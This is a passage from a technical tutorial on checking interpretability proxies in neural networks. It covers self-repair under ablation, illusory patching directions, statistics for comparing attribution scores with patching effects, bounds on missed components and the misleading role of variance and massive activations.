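As an invented example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication. They recommend either holding the scale factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

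### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisits the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Removing three of the main heads that copy the right name lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be found by studying components one at a time in the intact model, or by ablating them one at a time. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect (zero) as a component that does nothing, so any score built from these will rank the two equally.

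They solve this by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

They then tested whether the heads that the method ranked highest do the repairing. They removed the main heads again, but fixed the outputs of the top eight at their intact-model values so that those heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they fixed eight random heads instead. Rescaling does not explain the result, because with the scale factors held fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth and the method separated them from other heads better than before.

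The method depends on removing the right heads first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking found the backup heads no better than chance. Outside this well-studied case, the growth in a head's effect agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Repair may be the release of a brake

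*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. The usual explanation is that a backup component switches on when the main one fails. Rushing and Nanda had described a simple case of opposition, in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that reads it subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though no backup has switched on.

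Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Rather than simply deleting these core neurons, they changed their values gradually, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Their dose $\lambda$ is 1 when a core neuron has its normal value, 0 halfway to its value on the partner statement, and −1 when it takes the partner's value. They then measured how much each of a set of later neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

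$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part of component $r$'s contribution that does not depend on the dose. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component works against the core's signal, as a counterweight. A spare part that switches on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then jump. The responses were close to straight lines instead, and lines fitted to three doses predicted two others well. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights.

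These proportions are weak evidence of how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. All the evidence from the larger models comes from one task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also repeated the test on the name-completion heads of GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all of them counterweights.

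Other experiments also suggest a gradual response. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the backup response in Pythia-410M grew as the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, while the suppression of copied words faded almost to nothing. But cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so direct inhibition between the two cannot fully explain it.

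Measuring interventions by dose also reveals a problem with standard ablations. Suppose a core neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −3, well past a full swap. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +3, which triples the neuron's normal signal. An experimenter who averages over both prompts and reports the result as a deletion has combined a reversal with an amplification.

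Repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked head 9.9 of the name-completion circuit as the model trained further on that task. The head's self-repair grew steadily, then shifted abruptly, so self-repair measured in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Directions that only seem to carry information

Patching a single direction, rather than a whole component, can create an effect where the model normally has none. To patch direction $\mathbf{v}$ from prompt A into prompt B, the experimenter changes B's activation to

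$$\mathbf{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far each prompt's activation extends along $\mathbf{v}$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can succeed even if the model does not use $\mathbf{v}$ to carry the information in question.

Patching along one direction in a component can make the model appear to use information that it ignores. For example, a component might hold two numbers. The first is 4 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but changing it would change the output. A's activation is therefore (4, 0) and B's is (0, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal between the two axes changes B's activation to (2, 2). The second number is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, so the output changes as though the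 model had used the information from A. Patching the whole component would have given (4, 0) and left the output unchanged.

In general, if $\mathbf{v}$ combines an unused and a dormant direction in equal parts, the patch moves the activation along the dormant one by half as much as the prompts differ along the unused one. MLPs have many unused directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Methods that search for a direction by optimising the effect of its patch can easily find a mixture of unused and dormant directions.

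Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in the name-completion task. It seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They found a similar effect in factual recall, where changing a layer's weights can alter a fact that the layer does not store. For name completion, they also found a direction in the residual stream that did carry the names' position, and they supported this finding with further experiments on the mechanism.

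*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition is too broad because it counts even intuitive, desirable explanations as illusions. It attributes the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Part of the dispute is over how to describe the same mathematics. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could also see an illusory direction as one of two real signals that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair.

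The algebra suggests two checks that are useful whether or not "illusion" is the right word. One is to patch the whole component and see whether the effect survives. The other is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers and patch along what remains. In the example, only the second number remains, and patching it does nothing. Neither check can rule out two real signals that cancel, but a direction that fails both needs independent evidence before anyone treats it as where a model stores something.

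### How much correct measurements vary

Even a well-built intervention has different effects on different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when the same effects were estimated from gradients.

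A single prompt is therefore poor evidence, but an average over many prompts can be good evidence. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts brings the standard error to 5% of the mean. The gradient estimate needs at least four times as many prompts for the same precision, and more prompts will not remove any bias in it.

Small errors matter more once a researcher applies a cut-off, because they can move components near it from one side to the other. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their prompts, reran a gradient-based search for circuits in three models and compared the results. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The researchers tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The experiment does not separate variation in the true effects from noise in the gradient method,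 so a search based on exact patching might give more stable circuits.

### Random networks as a control

It is easy to mistake useless attention heads for important ones when testing many heads without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, testing 144 useless heads would flag about seven of them. In 2009, neuroscientists showed the same problem by displaying photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They deliberately left out the correction and found "active" regions in its brain.

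*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter control, which is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, and $B$ is the number of random copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies whose } T \text{ is at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach a value just below 0.05. Cheaper versions randomise only some layers or rotate the activations at random.

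The paper tested this control on probes, which are small classifiers that predict information from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The word vectors already contain much of this information, and random layers preserve it.

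None of these experiments involved ablation, and an ablation effect in a random network would be real. The control is more useful for comparing a proxy with an ablation, and the paper lists the correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects as one possible $T$. A component with a very large output might have a high attribution score and a large intervention effect even in an untrained network. If the correlation is just as strong in random copies of the network, it reflects the architecture and gives no evidence that the proxy can find what the model learned.

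### Checks in order

A near-zero ablation effect is evidence against a proxy only after the experimenter has ruled out a misplaced hook, a saturated metric and self-repair. The checks below start with the faults that would invalidate the later checks.

1. Test the hook on one prompt. It should change only the intended numbers, before any step that mixes components, and removing it should restore the original output exactly.
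2. Look at the metric before any ablation. If accuracy is near 0% or 100%, switch to log-probability or the logit difference.
3. Repeat the ablation with the normalisation scale held fixed. If the effect grows, rescaling was hiding part of it.
4. Choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another, against random components and components from the same layers. Add a second task before calling the effect specific to the first.
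5. Compare the ablation effect with the direct effect. If the ablation costs less, suspect self-repair, remove the top components together and test the remaining ones again, including those that scored zero.
6. Where prompts come in pairs, move the activation towards its partner's value in steps. Check where zero or the mean falls on that line for each prompt.
7. For a single direction, patch the whole component too, then patch again without the part of the direction that later layers cannot read.
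8. Report the spread across prompts as well as the average, and rerun the selection on resampled prompts to see which components stay in.
9. Repeat the comparison between proxy and ablation on at least 20 randomised copies of the network, and report how much better the trained model does.

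## Measure how well the score and the intervention agree

Once the intervention passes these checks, a researcher can compare its effects with the proxy's scores. Papers usually summarize the comparison in one number, but that number can be good even when the proxy misses the components that matter.

### What each statistic can miss

Suppose a network has 1,000 components and a proxy puts them in exactly the right order, except that it ranks the most important one 500th. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings, is

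$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of components and $d$ is the difference between a component's two ranks. The misplaced component contributes $499^2$ to the sum. Another 499 components each move up one place and contribute 1, so $\sum d^2 = 249{,}500$ and $\rho = 0.9985$. A paper could truthfully report near-perfect agreement for a proxy that missed the most important component in the network.

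Pearson's correlation, which compares values instead of ranks, can be high because of a single large component. Suppose one of 1,000 components has a score and an effect of 10. The other 999 have small scores and effects, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their scores are unrelated to their effects. The correlation across all 1,000 is still 0.91.

| Statistic | What it compares | What it can hide |
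|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Two complete orderings | A misplaced top component, or a good shortlist above a jumble of tiny effects |
| Pearson's correlation | Values, apart from their scale | Errors in all but the largest effects, or scores that are all ten times too small |
| Top-k overlap | Membership of two shortlists | Which component is missing and how far down it is |
| Sign agreement | The direction of each effect | Any error in size |
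| Average error in size | Values | Whether the errors fall on important components |
| Cost of verified recall | Forward passes needed to find and verify the K largest effects | Errors in size and sign |

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that attribution patching missed an important component in GPT-2 small. On the name-completion task, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest patching effect of the 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The two methods' top-20 lists shared the other 19 heads. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.568. Zhang and Wang then applied a correction that moved the head up to 12th, so the two top-20 lists contained the same heads, but τ hardly changed, at 0.567.

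A score can also rank components well but estimate the sizes of their effects poorly. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Gemma 2 2B on factual recall had the highest τ of the seven cases for which they report it (0.72), but an error of 52%. Pythia-410M on name completion had the lowest τ (0.35) and an error of only 22%.

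Agreement in one model is weak evidence of agreement in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the rank correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5, both robot-control models. Some of the errors for π0.5 were sign errors. When the experimenters reversed direction words such as "left" in the robot's instructions, attribution patching gave effects near zero or slightly positive at four layers where exact patching gave strongly negative ones. Many comparisons use absolute values, which would count a score with the right size but the wrong sign as a success. Leaving out the direction words raised the rank correlation only to 0.251, so sign errors don't fully explain the low correlation.

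A low correlation may also mean that the two numbers measure different things. *reward-lens* compared attribution scores with patching effects across 64 components of reward models, on six pairs of answers. No rank correlation exceeded 0.3, and three were negative. On one pair, the three components with the highest attribution scores were the MLPs in the last three layers, while the three with the largest patching effects were all in the first two layers. Attribution measured each component's direct contribution to the reward, while patching measured its total effect, so neither was necessarily wrong.

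### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues judge a proxy by the work it leaves to do. A researcher computes the scores, then patches components one by one from the top of the ranking down. The cost of verified recall is the number of forward passes before this process has covered the $K$ components with the largest true effects:

$$C(K) = C_{\text{scores}} + \max_{n \,\in\, \text{top } K} r(n)$$

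Here $C_{\text{scores}}$ is the amount of computation needed to get the scores, and $r(n)$ is component $n$'s place in the proxy's ranking. In the example with 1,000 components, $\rho$ is 0.9985, but finding the most important component takes 500 patching runs instead of the one run a perfect ranking would need.

As in the invented network, verification removes false positives quickly but doesn't test components below the stopping point. Ruling out twenty useless components at the top of the list would take only 20 forward passes. A researcher who stops at place 200 misses the large effect at place 500, and finding it by searching the remaining 800 components at random would take about 400 runs on average.

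Kramár and colleagues compare proxies with a single figure. For each $K$, they divide the compute needed to find the top $K$ components by the compute needed with a perfect ranking, then take a geometric mean of these ratios with weight $1/K$. The weighting makes values of $K$ from 1 to 10 count roughly as much as values from 10 to 100. One top component that the proxy ranks too low can determine the compute needed to find the whole top $K$, so they also report the compute needed to find only 90% of it. On Pythia-12B, this showed that their improved method missed only a small minority of the components.

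These compute requirements help researchers choose between methods, but nobody can calculate them without first patching every component, so many of the published tests use a single prompt pair. The tests also don't measure how well the proxies estimate effect sizes, because Kramár and colleagues assumed that researchers would measure the top effects directly.

### Estimating every effect from random subsets

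On a large model, a researcher needs some way to look for missed components without patching each one. Kramár and colleagues do this by patching many at once:

1. Draw a prompt pair, and put each component in a subset with a small probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat with new subsets and prompt pairs.
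4. For each component, take the average change over the runs that included it and subtract the average over the runs that left it out.

In symbols, if $\eta$ is a random subset and $I(\eta)$ is the effect of patching it, the estimate for component $n$ is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \text{mean}\big[I(\eta) : n \in \eta\big] - \text{mean}\big[I(\eta) : n \notin \eta\big]$$

Every run adds to the estimate for every component. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 runs, each component is in about 100 subsets, and the effects of the other randomly chosen components in those subsets tend to average out.

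The estimate is unbiased if the effects of components simply add up. If pairs of components interact, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p\sum_{n' \neq n}\sigma_{nn'}$$

where $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the difference between the effect of patching both components and the sum of their separate effects. For C and D in the invented network, it is 1.8. With $p = 0.01$, the expected estimate for D is 0.018, close to its single-ablation effect of zero. With $p = 0.5$, it would be 0.9. A small $p$ keeps the estimate close to what patching one component would show, and for the same reason it does little to reveal backups. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

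*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of communication between language models, uses a related method with far fewer runs. It zeroed about 5% of a model's 1,152 attention heads at a time, in 200 random combinations, and recorded the change in accuracy on 100 problems. It then fitted a Lasso regression, which models each change as a sum of individual heads' contributions and pushes most contributions to zero. Each head was zeroed in only about ten combinations, so the ranking depends heavily on the assumption that few heads matter. The paper describes the additive model as a heuristic for ranking.

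### Bounding the largest missed effect

The random-subset runs can also show how large a missed effect could be. Kramár and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Set aside the components with the highest proxy scores (1,024 in one experiment).
2. Run the random-subset procedure on the rest. For each component, keep the two averages, their standard deviations $s_+$ and $s_-$, and the numbers of runs $c_+$ and $c_-$.
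3. Pick a threshold $\theta$ and suppose, for each component, that its true effect is at least $\theta$.
4. Measure how far the estimate falls short of $\theta$, in units of its standard error:

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\hat{I}(n)|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/c_+ + s_-^2/c_-}}$$

5. Convert each $t_n$ to a p-value with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of runs to have different variances. A small p-value is evidence that the component's effect is below $\theta$.
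6. Take the largest p-value among all the components.
7. Find the lowest $\theta$ at which that p-value is still no more than 0.01. This is a 99% upper bound on the largest missed effect.

Suppose a component has an estimated effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. For $\theta = 0.05$, $t$ is 3 and the p-value is about 0.001. The lowest threshold that passes at 99% is about $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.01 = 0.043$. The bound is the highest such threshold among the remaining components.

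This procedure needs no correction for multiple testing, even with thousands of tests, because the researcher concludes that no effect is large only if every component passes. If a component has an effect of $\theta$ or more, the chance of wrongly passing it is at most 1%, however many others there are. A correction is usually needed when researchers are looking for at least one effect, because each extra component adds another chance of a false alarm.

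In one example from Kramár and colleagues, the bound detected the largest missed effect reasonably early. In another, which averaged over many prompt pairs, the score had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. This second check took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair.

The test assumes that the estimates are nearly unbiased and roughly normally distributed. Where that is in doubt, Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap (resampling the recorded runs). The test bounds only a component's average effect. Kramár and colleagues saw some components that mattered a great deal for one name and hardly at all for others, and averaging over all names makes such an effect look small. For a rare but dangerous behaviour, the researcher would need to choose prompts on which it occurs.

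### Patching a sample of the rejected components

A simpler check is to patch some of the rejected components one at a time. Suppose a proxy scores 10,000 components and the researcher keeps the top 200. They then patch 300 chosen at random from the other 9,800, and none has an effect above their threshold for a large effect.

If a fraction $q$ of the rejected components had large effects, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be about $(1-q)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on $q$. Finding none is therefore compatible with up to about 98 missed components among the 9,800 rejected, nearly half as many as the shortlist contains.

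When $n$ samples contain no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is roughly $3/n$. To get the number of possible misses below 10, the researcher needs $9{,}800 \times 3/n < 10$, or roughly 3,000 samples. The formula doesn't account for the researcher never patching the same component twice. Correcting for this improves the figures slightly, to 95 possible misses after 300 samples and about 2,500 samples to get below 10.

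This approach is poor at ruling out a single missed component. To have a 95% chance of finding it, a researcher would have to patch 95% of the pool, or 9,310 components. The random-subset test can find it with fewer runs because each run gives information about every component, but unlike patching components individually, it requires the effects to be nearly additive.

The sample must come from the rejected components, because the scores' accuracy for top-scoring components is a poor guide to their accuracy for lower-scoring ones. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) showed this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* while trying to improve attribution patching on MLP neurons. When they used all 256 of their exact measurements per layer on the highest-scoring neurons, then shifted the remaining estimates by the median error they found, the average error rose in eight of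 nine settings and nearly doubled on name completion in Gemma 2 9B.

Spending part of the budget on a stratified sample, with equal numbers of neurons from each of eight score bands, gave better results. Shifting the estimates for unmeasured neurons by the median error in this sample cut the average error on the same task by 17% and took the same time as checking only the top scorers. Both methods shortlisted almost all of the ten largest effects, so the improvement was mostly in the estimates of effect size.

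### Fresh prompts, many tests and simple rivals

Testing components on fresh prompts, as Huang did, becomes more important as the number of candidates grows. If 10,000 components had no effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the largest measured effect would be about 0.4 by chance. That component's measured effect would probably fall towards zero on new prompts.

Cut-offs and corrections also need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to set them. Zhang and colleagues used one set of prompts to estimate attribution patching's typical error for individual attention heads, then corrected the heads' average scores on another set. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two models, but increased it by 52% on name completion in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B.

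The dead-salmon problem also gets worse as more components are tested. At the 5% significance level, about 500 of 10,000 useless components would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a BERT model with random weights had directions that passed such a test for a link with film-review sentiment.

Two corrections are standard. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005, and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05 \times i/10{,}000$, and accepts every component up to and including that position.

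Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both make real effects easier to miss, Bonferroni more so. A researcher shortlisting components for verification can use Benjamini–Hochberg or even no correction, since each false positive adds only one more run. A claim that a particular component matters should meet the stricter Bonferroni standard.

A proxy should also beat simple baselines that choose components at random or rank them by activation size or variance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) included random and variance-based selection in an experiment on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each method kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. Asiaee then swapped some of the remaining activations for their values on another image, and counted how often the reduced network's answer matched that of the full network under the same swap. When each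 unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the answers matched 99.0% of the time for the units with the highest variance and 95.4% of the time for units chosen at random. A new score that reached 95% in this test would therefore be no better than random selection.

### Looking at results as they arrive

Researchers seldom fix the number of measurements in advance. They look at early results, then stop if the answer seems clear or run more tests on whatever looks interesting. Bandit algorithms use a systematic rule to choose each test from the results so far. One of them, UCB1, always tests the option with the highest total of its average result and an allowance for uncertainty. Another, Thompson sampling, picks options at random, in proportion to their estimated chance of being the best. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) used such algorithms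 to decide which neurons to remove. UCB1 and Thompson sampling gave the best overall results and beat fixed rankings based on magnitude or changes in activation.

Adaptive testing creates two statistical problems. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single look at the data, so if a researcher checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks favourable, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. And if the researcher tests suspected failures more often than other cases, an unweighted average will overstate the failure rate.

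Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, deals with both. It first writes the claim as the average of a score between 0 and 1, taken over a stated set of inputs and a stated way of choosing interventions. For patching, the score is the fraction of the lost behaviour that the patch restores. The method then calculates a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each measurement. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average, so the researcher can stop measuring at any time.

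The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a number of measurements $n$ fixed in advance, the interval extends either side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. For a confidence sequence, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at the $n$th measurement, so that the chances of error at all the looks add up to $\delta$. After 2,000 measurements, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for someone who committed to 2,000 beforehand.

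A second version, based on betting, gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If that value is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The method therefore rules out every value for which the gambler has reached 20 coins.

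For adaptive testing, the method draws most interventions from the original distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, so an intervention drawn twice as often as it would be under the original distribution counts half as much.

In the digit network, certifying at least 90% agreement for the high-variance units took 64 measurements with the betting version and 1,141 with Hoeffding's. When the chance of swapping each unit rose from 10% to 50%, the best reduced network agreed with the original only 69% of the time and no reduced network could be certified at 90%, so a certificate means little unless the intervention distribution is reported with it.

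Asiaee also restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Each set recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour on average. The betting version certified at least 90% recovery for the set of 13 heads after 102 measurements, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. A set of three heads that copy the name into the output met the same threshold after 110 measurements. As with the "Nobel Peace" neuron, the restored outputs of these three heads already include the contributions of earlier heads. The certificate makes the estimate of recovery reliable, but Asiaee acknowledges that it can't show that recovery was the right thing to measure.

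Adaptive sampling did not speed up certification in five repeated runs on the digit network. Plain random sampling needed a median of 1,217 measurements to show that one reduced network had at least 90% agreement, while a sampler that learned from past failures needed 3,800. To show that a poor network had less than 70% agreement, random sampling needed 88 measurements and the adaptive sampler needed 118. Five runs are limited evidence, but they give no reason to expect adaptive sampling to save measurements when the aim is to certify an average.

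Asiaee suggests dividing $\delta$ by the number of components when a researcher scans many of them. With a fixed sample and Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 measurements for a single component and about 2,580 for each of 10,000 components, which is only 3.5 times as many per component.

The same reasoning applies to the 300 rejected components. If the score is 1 when a component's effect is large and 0 otherwise, the average is the fraction of rejected components that the proxy missed. With no large effects in 300 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7%, or nearly 700 of the 9,800 rejected components, while the exact binomial calculation gives 1%. But the 1% bound holds only if the researcher chose the sample size of 300 before starting. A researcher who might have stopped at 100, or continued to 500 after an unwelcome result, needs a confidence sequence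 instead.

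## Treat variance, sparsity and other activation scores as leads

A component's importance depends on both its activations and how other parts of the network use them. Activation scores, which here include how well a component's activations track some property of the text, measure only the activations.

### Variation times sensitivity

Suppose that raising a component's activation $a$ by 1 always raises the output by $g$. Mean ablation then changes the output by $g(\bar{a} - a)$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. Squaring this and averaging over prompts gives

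$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{change in output})^2\big] = g^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

Importance is therefore sensitivity ($g^2$) multiplied by variation. Two components of the invented network show how far the factors can pull apart, if each takes its listed value on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest:

| Component | Standard deviation | Slope $g$ | Typical effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
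| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A varies ten times as much as B but has a thirtieth of the effect. The formula doesn't apply to E, whose slope is 4 below the point where it saturates and zero above it.

Variance alone ranks components correctly when sensitivity is the same for every component. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a version of this for pruning (removing units to make a network smaller). If the loss has the same curvature $\alpha$ with respect to every unit in a layer, the estimated damage from replacing a unit with its mean is $\frac{\alpha}{2}\mathrm{Var}(a)$, so ranking by variance is the same as ranking by estimated damage. The theorem compares only units in the same layer, and its usefulness depends on how similar the sensitivities are in real networks.

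### What happens when only the high-variance directions remain

Salfati tested variance on the residual stream of GPT-2 using principal components, which are directions in activation space, each chosen in turn to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. After block 3 (the paper's word for a layer), two of the 768 directions held 90% of the variance. Salfati then kept only the top directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The last column below converts perplexity into the rise in loss, in nats (units of natural logarithm).

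| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |

Salfati found that discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity, so even that small share was not negligible. The test used only 16 held-out text samples, but the increase is far too large to be noise.

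Salfati's experiment kept the high-variance directions and removed the others, so it shows that the low-variance directions matter. Salfati draws the stronger conclusion that the high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones. The experiment can't show this, because that would require removing the high-variance directions and keeping the rest.

A second result is also weak evidence for the stronger conclusion. In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions with the most variance after block 15 with the 128 directions at the same point that best predict the last block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%, but two unrelated sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%, because the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. By this measure, high-variance directions are about as predictive as random ones. However, canonical correlation analysis, the method used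 to find the predictive directions, rescales directions so that their variance hardly counts. It ranks a low-variance direction that tracks the last block's output closely above a high-variance one that tracks it loosely. It also measures correlation, so it can't establish what removing either set would do.

Salfati also added a small amount of noise along each principal direction in turn and found that the output was about equally sensitive to all 768. Multiplying concentrated variance by uniform sensitivity gives a product that is just as concentrated, so Salfati is wrong to conclude that the product must be spread broadly. If sensitivity were uniform, variance would rank the directions correctly, and two of them would carry 90% of the importance. The perplexity results rule that out, so the averaged sensitivities must be missing something.

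Salfati works at fraQtl AI Research, a compression company, and wrote the paper as a companion to another that favours storing every direction less precisely over discarding some. Because the results fit that position, independent evidence is more valuable.

### Massive activations: when size does matter

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides some of that evidence. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. According to earlier work that the paper summarises, early layers write them to create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In the middle layers of ten language models, these values caused the first principal component to account for between 70% and 99.9% of all variance. In GPT-2, the share was 97%.

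Delisle and Tan ran each model on SAE reconstructions of its activations, took the latents best aligned with the first principal component (the direction with the most variance), and deleted only the part of their output along that component. Loss rose by 0.8 nats in GPT-2, 2.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.1 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which multiplies Qwen's perplexity by more than 400. The increase was much smaller in other models, such as Gemma-2-2B (0.2) and Pythia-70M (0.1). So the direction with the most variance can be among the most important in the network, contrary to the stronger reading of Salfati's results.

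Variance still greatly exaggerates the importance of GPT-2's highest-variance direction relative to other directions. Removing most of that direction, which has 97% of the variance, raised the loss by 0.8 nats, while Salfati raised it by 1.1 nats by removing directions with about 0.1%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different layers in different ways.

Massive activations may also explain the puzzle about uniform sensitivity. A few tokens can supply nearly all the variance along a direction that hardly varies on the others. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token position in Llama-3.1-8B, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%. The variance over all tokens had mainly reflected that one position, while the loss is an average over every position. If GPT-2 is similar, Salfati's high-variance directions could strongly affect the loss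 at a few tokens, while the low-variance directions account for most of the effect at the rest. Leaving out the first token doesn't always help, however, since the first component's share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%.

### How one large direction distorts SAE scores

The same concentration affects variance explained, the usual measure of how well an SAE reproduces activations. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

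$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_1 + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_1$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained fractions along that component and outside it. An SAE that reproduces the first component almost perfectly makes $U_1$ nearly zero, so the total understates the error elsewhere by a factor of $1/(1-w_1)$. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Some SAEs that other groups have released show the same problem. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically about twice the total error.

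Massive activations can also make ablation results misleading. Suppose an SAE reproduces the vector (10, 0) with two latents that write (5, 20) and (5, −20), so their vertical parts cancel. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of 100, while removing only one leaves 425, of which 400 comes from the vertical part that no longer cancels. Each latent therefore looks very important when ablated alone, but most of that error comes from how this SAE happened to divide the signal, and another SAE could divide it differently.

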